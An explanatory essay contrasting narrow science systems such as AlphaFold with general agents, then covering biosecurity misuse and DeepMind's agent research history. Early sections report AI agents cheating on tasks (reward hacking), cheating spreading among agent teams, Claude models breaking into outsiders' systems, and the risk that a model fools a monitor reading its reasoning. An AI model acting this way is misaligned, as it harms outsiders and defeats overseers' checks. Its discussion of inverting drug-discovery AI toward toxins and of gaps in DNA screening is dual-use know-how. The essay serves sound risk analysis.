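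These figures, published in December, come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from Faisal's report on it:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
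| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The numbers are rough: Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. But the gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be chance, and all the models are general agents. Generality and agency make this kind of misconduct possible, but how often it happens seems to depend heavily on how a developer trains its models. Google's results also show that AlphaFold's good record is weak evidence about the company's other systems.

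Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading when agents work in teams, as they do in some of DeepMind's science systems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

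Attacks as serious as the one AISI found appear to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found four cases in which Claude models had broken into outsiders' systems, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and no others of similar severity. The search did not cover AISI's test. An earlier, smaller search missed one of the four cases, so the larger one may have missed cases too.

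*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident listed. But Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model that convinces itself its target is simulated may also convince a monitor reading its reasoning.

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher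 risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither.

Limited ability is also a large part of why AlphaFold is safe. But AlphaFold will never learn to attack a software project, whereas developers are working hard to make general agents more capable. METR's reason for reassurance will therefore weaken with each new model.

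### An experiment nobody seems to have run

AlphaFold's clean record is not directly comparable to the misconduct of general agents. AISI asked the models it tested to break into computers, connected them to the internet and removed some of their safeguards, while DeepMind asked AlphaFold to predict atomic coordinates. Gray Swan gave agents chances to cheat, so its percentages do not measure how often they cheat in everyday use. Companies and institutes also look much harder for misconduct in general agents because they expect to find it.

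Part of the difference is clear without an experiment, since AlphaFold cannot create fake accounts if it has no way to create accounts. Systems like AlphaEvolve are harder to judge because they put a general-purpose model inside a narrow process. AlphaEvolve cheated as agents do, but it could only submit programs to an evaluator, so its cheating led only to wrong answers. This suggests that restricting what a system can do limits the damage even if the system still tends to cheat. The evidence is weak, because AlphaEvolve and the agents of 2026 used different models on different tasks.

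A researcher could test the idea by giving the same model the same tasks and the same flawed evaluator, and changing only what the model is allowed to do. In one group of runs it could only submit answers, in a second it could also run commands on an isolated computer, and in a third it could also use a simulated internet. Adding narrow models trained only for those tasks would show whether general knowledge makes cheating more likely. No one seems to have published such a comparison. Vaid's experiments are well controlled, but they compare general agents only with each other.

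Until someone runs a test, the claim that narrow predictors are safer than general agents rests on good reasoning about what each can do. There is much less support for the claim that a general model becomes safe once it works inside a narrow process.

### How much useful work can anyone check?

A common objection to relying on checkable systems is that no automatic check exists for most useful work. No program can determine whether a research plan is wise or a hypothesis is worth a year of someone's time.

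Even in mathematics, automatic checks are sometimes unavailable. AlphaEvolve worked on Kakeya sets, collections of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. Mathematicians want to know how small these sets can be. In three dimensions, Deep Think proved a formula for the size of one of AlphaEvolve's sets, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof and the researchers had no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so they had to check the proof by hand.

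One reply is that checkable problems can still be important and very hard. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) uses problems that require mathematical discovery but have answers a simple program can check. People can also divide a large task into parts and check each one, as LEAP does with lemmas. This works well for proofs, because correct lemmas together prove the theorem. It works less well for a research programme, where every experiment can be sound and the programme can still answer the wrong question.

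A better reply is that safety from misalignment does not depend mainly on checking results. A narrow model can predict things that nobody can confirm for years, and its users risk only being wrong. Supporters of narrow systems can therefore accept much uncheckable work. But they have to give up uncheckable work by general agents with wide freedom to act, so people would make the plans and approve the actions.

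This would slow some fields much more than others. A few days of human review would hardly delay a drug, but the waiting that Gwern describes could take up most of a project's time in programming and AI research, where companies competing to build AGI most want speed.

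## Whether narrow biology systems can be misused

A person can use a narrow system to cause harm even though the system has no goals of its own. Biology is a hard test of the idea that narrow systems are safe, because much of it is dual-use, meaning it can help people make medicines or weapons. Hassabis acknowledged to Perrigo that anyone who inverted the goals of a system for finding cures could use it to find toxins. He called it "a really hard conundrum" to give these tools to good actors while keeping them from everyone else.

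### A drug-discovery program in reverse

The best-known demonstration came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new drugs. The organisers of a Swiss conference on security threats asked it to talk about how people might misuse such technology. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that the company's researchers made a few changes so that their program would favour toxic molecules, and that it was designing deadly ones in under six hours. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition puts the total at 40,000.

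*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, by Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and a colleague from the company (2022), describes the exercise, which took place entirely on a computer. A prediction that a molecule is toxic may be wrong, and somebody would still have to make the molecule, which is often difficult. The researchers were also experts using their own software, so the exercise does not show what an outsider could have done with that software.

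Fabio Urbina, who works for the company, said the experience felt surreal because it "wasn't any different from something we had done before", according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The program was narrow, took no actions in the world, and produced results that a laboratory could have checked. These features didn't prevent the misuse, because the program was doing what its users wanted.

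### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who designs a harmful protein on a computer still has to produce it. Laboratories commonly order DNA from specialist companies, many of which screen orders for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that researchers at Microsoft realised in 2023 that the screening software often missed AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins. A new design can differ too much from the original for the software to recognise it.

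The researchers treated this as a security flaw. They alerted American officials and an international consortium of DNA companies, and kept the problem from the public while they worked on a patch. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* says the work took ten months and that DNA companies around the world received the patch.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) reports tests of the screening software with four DNA companies. Before the update, the software missed thousands of AI-designed variants. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a second-hand summary, puts detection after the update at about 97% and calls the fix incomplete. Some of the roughly 3% still missed would probably not work as proteins, since a design can pass screening and still fail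 in a cell.

The patch also helps only where companies use it. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says screening is uneven across the industry and that list-based methods will probably fail to detect AI-generated threats over time. Even so, screening has an advantage over most rules for AI because it can stop a dangerous order whether a narrow tool, a chatbot or a person designed the sequence.

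### Designing whole genomes

In 2025, researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. ScienceBlog reports that 16 of the designs worked, or about 5.6%, which implies that the researchers tested around 285. The successful viruses suppressed their target bacteria and left unrelated strains unharmed, as a doctor would want from a treatment for a bacterial infection. Viruses of this kind do not infect people.

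This was still a real advance in what scientists can design, because the parts of a genome have to work together, but it is only limited evidence about more dangerous viruses. *From prompts to genomes* (2026) explains that a model can write realistic DNA without producing a working genome, and that a viral genome also has to suit its host. It adds that the more a design differs from known sequences, the less researchers can learn about its safety by comparing it with them. DNA screening is also less informative for unfamiliar designs.

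### What developers restrict

Developers of biology models have mostly relied on limiting access and withholding training data. AlphaFold 3's web server won't make predictions for certain viral proteins, according to *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper about another biology model. DeepMind released the trained model itself only for academic research.

Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) sets out a four-step process for models like Gemini: threat modelling, evaluations, mitigations and monitoring. The company works with its own biologists, security experts and outside partners to identify threats and test models against them. It is also trying to adapt its watermarking technology so that DNA companies can recognise AI-generated sequences. Watermarks could help identify designs only from models whose developers choose to add them.

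The same document mentions AlphaGenome, DeepMind's model for predicting the effects of mutations, as a possible way to identify new pathogens. It does not state the terms on which outsiders can use AlphaGenome or report any test of whether the restrictions on AlphaFold 3 work, so there is little public evidence about how effective either system's safeguards are.

Restrictions on one program also matter less when researchers can download others. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) says in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that the open-source model Boltz-2 is widely used for protein structure prediction. By contrast, Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’* reports that Isomorphic Labs has kept its powerful successor to AlphaFold 3 to itself. Isomorphic has a commercial reason to do this, but secrecy may also prevent some misuse. NTI points out that secrecy also leaves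 outsiders knowing less about what the model can do.

The evidence is better for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from more than 100,000 species. Its developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. According to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*, the model produced only random DNA when researchers asked it for viruses that infect people. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) adds that leaving out the data made Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses. Researchers who want to understand a human virus need those predictions, so the safeguard also makes Evo 2 less useful to them.

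These tests used the model as its developers released it. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) says the developers shared the trained model, code and training data, so other people can modify Evo 2. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI companies, warns that further training may partly restore abilities that developers removed by filtering training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an experimental way to make such retraining less effective, but concludes that no single safeguard is enough. Leaving data out of training probably stops casual misuse of Evo 2, but it protects less against a specialist with time and computers.

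Developers also disagree about what to withhold. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models whose training data included human pathogens, and argues that the risk is much lower because the models analyse sequences and do not generate new ones. The distinction is reasonable, but someone could use a good analysis to improve a design made elsewhere.

### Do chatbots help beginners?

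Most biological design tools are hard for untrained people to use. A general-purpose chatbot can explain things in ordinary language and answer follow-up questions, so the concern is that it could help many more people. Two trials published in February 2026 tested this with novices and got very different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a laboratory, while *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave them problems to solve on a computer.

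| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Hands-on tasks that model the production of a virus | Eight sets of biology problems |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Comparison | Chatbots and the internet, or the internet alone | Chatbots and the internet, or the internet alone |
| Main result | 5.2% completed the core tasks with chatbots, 6.6% without | Chatbot users were 4.16 times as accurate |

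In the laboratory trial, the percentages represent four people with chatbots and five without, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that chatbots made success less likely. Chatbot users tended to get further through the steps, but both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the chatbot users' opinion of chatbots fell as the weeks went on.

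The computer-based trial suggests that novices with chatbots can now get expert-level answers. They beat experts on three of the four problem sets on which Zhang and colleagues compared the two groups. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no chatbots, so this may overstate what the novices achieved. The chatbots often scored higher alone than the novices using them, so people could gain more just by learning to use them better.

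The trials may have had different results because a chatbot can supply knowledge but not skill with laboratory equipment. That explanation looks less complete since Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, worked with other researchers to review the participants' chatbot conversations from the laboratory trial. They found that the mid-2025 chatbots had made important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Bad advice was therefore part of the barrier, and that part has shrunk. The reassuring result from 2025 is now out of date, though nobody has repeated the trial with newer models to see whether beginners would succeed.

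Developers began applying stronger safeguards before these trials were published. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had used before, partly because of its own tests with novices. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability, which NTI's *Risky Business* describes as a precaution in case the agent could meaningfully help novices cause severe harm.

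It is less clear how well those safeguards worked. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual use. Much of that information has legitimate uses, so a chatbot that provides it does not necessarily have failing safeguards. In the laboratory trial, the researchers had the safety filters switched off, so the result does not depend on chatbots refusing to help. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition reports that quite a few scientists think current measures against AI-designed bioweapons are enough.

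### More people, or more powerful people

Narrow biology tools mainly increase the harm experts can do, which the Frontier Model Forum calls raising the ceiling of harm. General-purpose models let more people cause harm, which the Forum calls lowering barriers to entry.

General-purpose models and narrow biology tools may increase risk in different ways, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one person in a million would try to cause mass harm with biology if they knew how. If 30,000 people know how, the expected number of attackers is 0.03, so there is about a 3% chance that there is at least one. If general-purpose models raised the number of capable people to 30 million, the expected number of attackers would be 30. A narrow tool that only experts could use would leave the expected number at 0.03, but might make an attack far worse if one happened.

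The real numbers are unknown, and experts may be more or less likely than other people to want to do harm. A government with a weapons programme already has experts, so it would gain more from better design tools than from a chatbot. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center think the most immediate risk is that language models and open-source biological tools both lower barriers. In the longer run, the danger from narrow tools depends on how much they can improve on what experts can already design, which is difficult to test safely.

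### When a general agent runs the narrow tool

The gap between experts and beginners shrinks if a general agent can operate the narrow tool. Today a user may need to know which program suits a problem, how to prepare the data and what the output means. An agent could do much of this for a beginner.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, by Lee, Worland and colleagues, examined this question for the research organisation RAND in June 2026. The Frontier Model Forum says recent evaluations, including this one, show that agents already have an initial ability to choose and operate biological tools. It warns that protections built into a tool may not be enough when an agent is running it. For riskier work, it recommends adding human review, activity logs and limits on the agent itself.

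Physical work is still an obstacle to misuse. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* argues that agents are increasingly good at planning and working with robots and software, but still struggle with hands-on laboratory technique and unclear results. They would therefore help a trained biologist more than someone with no laboratory experience, though better laboratory robots could change this.

This is an argument for the position Aguirre and others defend. If the world had narrow tools but no capable general agents, anyone who wanted to misuse a tool would still need expertise. Developers who build both remove some of that protection. Stopping now would not fully restore it, because people could keep using the models developers have already released.

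### Are narrow tools easier to control?

Supporters of narrow systems can reply that biological tools are few, easy to restrict and dangerous in known ways, so governments could regulate the risky ones and leave the rest alone. Evo 2's developers, for example, could list the viruses they wanted to exclude. Removing every dangerous idea from a model trained on most of the internet would be much harder, since the same facts appear in textbooks, news stories and conversations.

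The claim that the tools are few is getting weaker. Open-source developers keep releasing new ones, and a growing number of companies offer biological design services online, according to an expert interviewed by NTI. Agents may also help people build their own tools. A developer can easily restrict a tool while it runs on its own servers, but not after people have downloaded it.

"Dangerous in known ways" is true of AlphaFold but less true of Evo 2, which covers all of life and can both analyse and design DNA. Dave Burke, the Arc Institute's chief technology officer, compared Evo 2 to the core of an operating system that people could build many applications on, and expected beneficial uses that nobody had yet imagined. Its developers probably cannot foresee all the harmful uses either.

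The treaty drafted by Scher and his colleagues would limit computation, which can slow progress towards AGI but does not reliably separate harmless biology tools from dangerous ones. Evo 2's developers trained it for several months on more than 2,000 H100 chips. By the treaty's figures, that many chips would pass its upper limit in about six days, so a model like Evo 2 would need an exception. A small program for designing molecules, like the one in the 2022 demonstration, would probably need no approval.

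A better rule would depend on what a tool can do. Trump and colleagues propose that when tests show a worrying ability, the developer should delay general release so that outside experts can first strengthen defences, for example by updating DNA screening. The delay would end when the experts had finished specific work, not on a fixed date. An American order of June 2026 allows the government up to 30 days of voluntary early access to advanced models for cybersecurity, but the screening patch took ten months.

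Such a rule would need better safeguards than most developers have now. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers had done significant work evaluating the risks of chatbots and design tools, but that practical steps to reduce those risks were underdeveloped.

The evidence supports treating most narrow science systems as low-risk, but not exempting biological design tools from biosecurity review just because they are narrow. A weather model doesn't need that review, but a model that designs genomes does, even if it has no goals and can do nothing else. General-purpose models need review too, and the strongest case for limiting them in biology is that they could enable non-specialists to use biological design tools.

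## The general-agent research DeepMind pursued alongside its science

Biological design tools become riskier when a general agent can operate them, and DeepMind was working on general agents in the same years that AlphaFold made it famous. In July 2021, it published AlphaFold 2's method and announced agents that could play games they had never seen. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, DeepMind had trained a single network that could chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Because DeepMind did this work before it had to compete with ChatGPT, it is good evidence of the kind of laboratory DeepMind wanted to be.

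### The theory that reward is enough

David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo project, and his DeepMind colleagues Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton set out a theory of general agents in their 2021 paper *Reward is enough*. The theory concerns reinforcement learning, where a number called the reward measures how well an agent is doing. They suggested that an agent trying to maximise its reward in a rich enough environment would have to develop most of the abilities that people call intelligence. A squirrel trying to get as much food as possible, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and stop other squirrels from finding them. The researchers thought powerful agents of this kind could lead to AGI.

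This is a hypothesis, and it leaves open how long the learning would take, which could be far too long in practice even if reward is enough in principle. It also does not specify which reward a developer should choose, a serious gap because specification gaming is so common.

### XLand

In July 2021, DeepMind announced agents trained in XLand, a program that generates small three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) wanted an agent that could play a new game without further training, unlike AlphaZero, which had to train separately for each game.

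An XLand task combines a world, a goal for each player and the behaviour of the other players. The goals consist of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or standing near a yellow one. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, who tries to stay out of sight. The agent receives a first-person image and a description of its goal. It earns a point for every step in which its goal is met, and each game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

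Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks did not work well enough, because many were too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. In this experiment, reward was enough only when the researchers also had a program choose tasks during training. The program ran each candidate task ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acted at random, and kept the task only if the agent clearly beat the random player but still had room to improve. The researchers trained several agents at once and replaced weaker ones with slightly altered copies of stronger ones. They repeated the process for five generations, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the one before.

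Each agent in the last generation took 200 billion steps across 3.4 million tasks, according to Google DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). At the 50,000 steps a second that Stooke and colleagues report, those steps would take about 46 days.

The final agent scored in 95% of the test tasks, including every one that a person could solve, but by a lenient measure that required it to meet its goal for only one of 900 steps. In tasks that the researchers designed by hand, it met its goal for an average of 585 steps, which is a more demanding result. The test games included hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which it had played in training. On unfamiliar problems, it often moved objects around until it happened on an arrangement that satisfied the goal, then stopped. It sometimes made a ramp to reach a higher floor, though DeepMind admitted that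 such behaviour often looked accidental.

The announcement ended by inviting readers excited by the results to join the team. So DeepMind was openly recruiting people to work on general agents at the height of AlphaFold's fame.

### Gato

Gato followed in May 2022. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained Gato, a single network, on 604 tasks, using the same method as for language models. They converted words, parts of images, button presses and robot joint movements into one sequence of numbers, and the network learned to predict the next word or action from what had come before. To play a game, it received an image of the screen, predicted which button an expert would press, pressed it, and then repeated the process with the next image.

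Gato, a general agent, learned mostly from recordings of specialised agents that had each mastered one task through reinforcement learning. It copied their behaviour and did not try to maximise a reward itself, although Reed and colleagues saw no reason in principle why a later version could not.

On more than 450 of the 604 tasks, Gato got at least halfway from a random player's score to that of the expert it was trained to imitate. It reached the average human score in 23 Atari games. A similar network trained only on Atari did so in 44, so Gato's broader training made it worse at Atari. But that training helped it learn some new tasks. Gato had already been trained to stack red blocks on blue ones, and the researchers then gave it 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took less than three hours to collect. It succeeded 60% of the time on a real robot, while a network trained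 only on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

Gato's replies in conversation were often superficial or wrong. Reed and colleagues expected larger versions to do better at everything, and wrote that general models that use computing power well have tended to overtake specialised ones "eventually". DeepMind's Mathematical Olympiad results later fitted this prediction, but its weather and genetics models have not.

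The researchers also warned that making AGI safe might be harder if one agent could act through many different bodies. They thought methods for preventing harm from such agents were underdeveloped, and they did not release Gato to users.

### The Adaptive Agent

People usually get better at an unfamiliar game within a few minutes. In January 2023, DeepMind published *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, a paper on its attempt to build an agent that could do the same.

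The researchers added hidden rules to XLand. For example, if a yellow sphere came near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube might take their place. The agent had to discover these rules by experiment, and the researchers compared this process to a toy version of chemistry. The new version of XLand allowed more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

During training, the agent played each task up to six times in a row. The world reset after every attempt, but the agent kept its memory of what had happened. Reinforcement learning therefore rewarded it for using early attempts to find out how the world worked and later ones to apply what it had found. When the researchers tested the agent, its network no longer changed, so any improvement came from its memory.

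The agent improved with practice on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 tasks that the researchers had designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as people did, though some people complained of a delay between pressing a key and seeing the result, which may have lowered their scores. People could still solve a few tasks that the agent could not, including one that required using one object to push another. That situation was extremely rare in the agent's training, so its ability to adapt still depended on what it had practised.

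### SIMA and SIMA 2

XLand's worlds were made of simple blocks and ramps. In 2024 DeepMind moved to commercial video games with SIMA (Scalable, Instructable, Multiworld Agent). Like a human player, SIMA had only an image of the screen and control of a keyboard and mouse (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*). Users gave it instructions in ordinary language. It learned mostly by imitating recordings of people playing, and it started from networks already trained on images and video.

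The researchers tested SIMA on 1,485 short tasks in seven environments, such as collecting raspberries or going to a spaceship. On average, it did 67% better than agents trained on a single environment. This is the opposite of Gato's result at Atari. The SIMA games had more in common, since walking towards an object or opening a menu works similarly in most of them. SIMA still failed many tasks, especially those requiring precise movements, such as fighting and building.

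*SIMA 2* (2025) describes the agent's successor, built from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of DeepMind's main product, Gemini. DeepMind first trained it on a mixture of recorded games and data like Gemini's original training data, so that it would learn to play without forgetting how to talk and reason. A larger Gemini model wrote out possible reasoning behind some of the recorded actions, and SIMA 2 learned to produce such reasoning itself. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. When a user told SIMA 2 to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, it worked out that this meant the red one and walked there.

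SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the original SIMA and came close to experienced human players in the games it had trained on. The comparison slightly favors the agent because people faced the same time limits, some as short as three seconds. DeepMind had also made its tests stricter. For some tasks, a message had to stay on the screen for several seconds to count as success, so an agent was less likely to pass by accident. The original SIMA scored lower on the new tests than on the old ones.

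DeepMind also let SIMA 2 teach itself in places it had never seen. One Gemini model suggested tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored the attempts. SIMA 2 then trained on the results. This means people don't have to demonstrate each new skill, but the scores are no longer independent of Gemini, so SIMA 2 could learn to exploit Gemini's mistakes.

### Genie, a source of new worlds

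Commercial games are of limited use for training agents. Abi Raad and colleagues could not run hundreds of copies of each game for an experiment, because every copy needed its own graphics chip. Somebody also had to design each game. DeepMind's Genie programs generate the worlds instead.

Genie is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in an environment. At each moment it estimates

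P(next image | earlier images, latest action)

It shows the user or agent an image based on that estimate, waits for the next action and repeats the process. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a general agent could use such predictions to learn, plan and adapt to new tasks, because knowing how objects behave is useful in many places.

*Genie 4* (gen-ai.news, 2026) recounts that the first Genie, in early 2024, learned how interactive worlds behave from video alone, with no record of which buttons people had pressed. Genie 2 followed that December, and Google DeepMind (2024) said it could give future agents "a limitless curriculum of novel worlds". Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* reports that Genie 2's worlds lasted a minute at most and often went wrong much sooner. Genie 3, released in 2025, could respond in real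 time and keep a world consistent for several minutes.

DeepMind tested SIMA inside Genie 3's worlds. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* reports that DeepMind gave SIMA a goal but did not share it with Genie. Genie had to simulate the consequences of each action without that information, much as the real world responds to actions regardless of their purpose. SIMA 2 later practised in Genie 3's worlds too, with Gemini setting the tasks and judging the results.

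The newest version is Genie 4, which Raia Hadsell, who had also worked on Gato, announced with two colleagues on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, in *Genie 4*). It adds sound and more realistic movement, and it uses Gemini models to plan complicated events and keep the world coherent. Google DeepMind is also trying it for robotics, according to its *Genie 4* page. In one experiment, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a plan for a task and passed each step to Genie 4, which simulated the plan. DeepMind hopes this will give robots unlimited practice, but the experiment does not show that a real robot could carry out the plan.

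Objects in the simulation can also change or drift, especially in long sessions, and Genie 4 still supports only a few minutes of continuous use. An agent that practises in Genie may therefore learn the simulator's mistakes, a risk AlphaZero did not face because it trained with the exact rules of chess. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* objects that an AI system can create a convincing world without understanding the real one. That is a fair objection to treating Genie itself as evidence of near-human understanding. Genie could still help to train better agents if its mistakes were small enough, which DeepMind can check by testing those agents outside Genie.

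### The purposes DeepMind gave

DeepMind's researchers described the aims of this work in similar terms for more than five years.

| System | Date | Purpose in the developers' words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand | July 2021 | "solving intelligence to advance science and humanity" | Google DeepMind |
| Gato | May 2022 | "a useful general-purpose agent" | Reed and colleagues |
| Adaptive Agent | January 2023 | "an important milestone on the path towards general intelligence" | *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* |
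| SIMA | 2024 | "a key challenge for creating general AI" | Abi Raad and colleagues |
| SIMA 2 | 2025 | "a critical step toward creating general-purpose, interactive agents" | *SIMA 2* |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" | Google DeepMind |

Only the first of these statements mentions science. DeepMind presented the later systems mainly as steps towards robots, interactive entertainment or general AI. This is consistent with Hassabis's claim that he wants AGI for science, since researchers usually describe the next use of their work rather than the final one. But a reader who knew only these projects would have little reason to think science was the company's main purpose.

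### A general AI laboratory before ChatGPT

These dates show that DeepMind was already working on general AI, not only narrow science, before ChatGPT was released. XLand and Gato both came before ChatGPT. The Adaptive Agent paper appeared about two months after it, but the work must have begun earlier, since the agents needed tens of billions of training steps. Two of DeepMind's founders are also credited on the research. Shane Legg co-wrote the SIMA paper, and the SIMA 2 team list includes both him and Hassabis, although these credits do not show how much either man contributed.

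This evidence is consistent with Hassabis's account, because he blames ChatGPT for the commercial race, not for DeepMind's goal of building AGI. DeepMind's decision not to release Gato fits his account too. In 2021 and 2022 the company was in some ways following his preferred path on a small scale, by giving biologists AlphaFold while keeping its general agents in-house. But that path included building general agents, so someone who wants narrow systems instead of AGI could support the release of AlphaFold and still object to Gato.

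The research also adds to the evidence against concealment. DeepMind published detailed papers about these agents, described them as general in some of the titles, and used the announcements to recruit. But AlphaFold could have drawn attention away from the agents, because far more people probably heard about the protein structures than about this work.

The papers do not show how DeepMind divided its staff and computing between the agent programme and the science. The XLand paper has 17 authors, the Gato paper 20 and the SIMA paper more than 90, while about two dozen people were running the protein project when it succeeded. These numbers suggest that AlphaFold was not unusually large compared with the agent projects, but an author may spend a few days or several years on a paper. The papers also report computing only for particular training runs, not the total for each part of the company.

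### Were these agents dangerous?

A defender of DeepMind can reply that playing with blocks in a simulated world is very different from connecting an agent to the internet. Abi Raad and colleagues pointed out that if SIMA crashed a spaceship, they could just restart the game. They kept SIMA in a closed environment and avoided very violent games. Gato did control a real robot arm, but it was stacking plastic blocks. None of this resembles the misconduct of the agents that companies have deployed more recently.

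The early agents were also small. Gato has about 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It trained for a million steps on batches of 512 sequences, each 1,024 items long, or about 524 billion items in total. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every item:

6 × 1.2 billion × 524 billion ≈ 3.8 × 10²¹ operations

DeepMind's most general agent of 2022 used less than half the computing that the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted would allow without approval, so the treaty's limit would not have stopped it. Evo 2, which cannot play a game or move a robot, would need an exception.

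Gato's size is a good reason to think it was safe, but a weaker defence of the research programme, which aimed to make agents more capable and eventually move them out of simulations. Reed and colleagues wanted to scale Gato up, and DeepMind says that practice in Genie 4 will bring agents closer to working in the physical world. SIMA plays games using a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, which are all a person needs to do almost any office job. Abi Raad and colleagues noted that some of the games' menus resemble those in tests of computer-using agents. SIMA's training would not make it a competent office worker, but a more capable agent could use the same interface to do far more than play games.

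It is less clear how much these projects contributed to the general agents people use now. XLand's agents and the Adaptive Agent learned to act almost from scratch, whereas SIMA 2 began with Gemini, which had already learned much from text, images and video. Gemini improved SIMA, but there is much less evidence that SIMA or its predecessors improved Gemini. The early agents are therefore stronger evidence of DeepMind's aims than of its influence on today's AI. This research could have more influence if agents learn skills in Genie's worlds that they can use outside them.

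## Where people, leadership and publication went in the Gemini years

DeepMind built SIMA 2 from Gemini, and since 2023 Google has organised more and more of the laboratory around Gemini models. In those years DeepMind also tightened its rules on publishing, broke up the AlphaFold team and lost several of its best-known researchers. These changes are consistent with critics' view that the science was cover for an AGI programme, but also with the view that DeepMind cared about science until competition interfered.

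### The merger with Google Brain

In late 2022 Google's executives declared a "code red" because they feared ChatGPT threatened the company's search business. The following April they merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, put Hassabis in charge of developing what both men described to staff as Google's "most capable and responsible general AI systems". Pichai said this research would help to power the company's next products. Jeff Dean became chief scientist and was to start with a series of models that could handle several types of data, such as text and images, which became Gemini. Research on health, climate and quantum computing stayed in a separate division, Google Research.

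The merger changed DeepMind mainly by requiring its research to supply Google's products. DeepMind had already wanted to build general AI since 2010.

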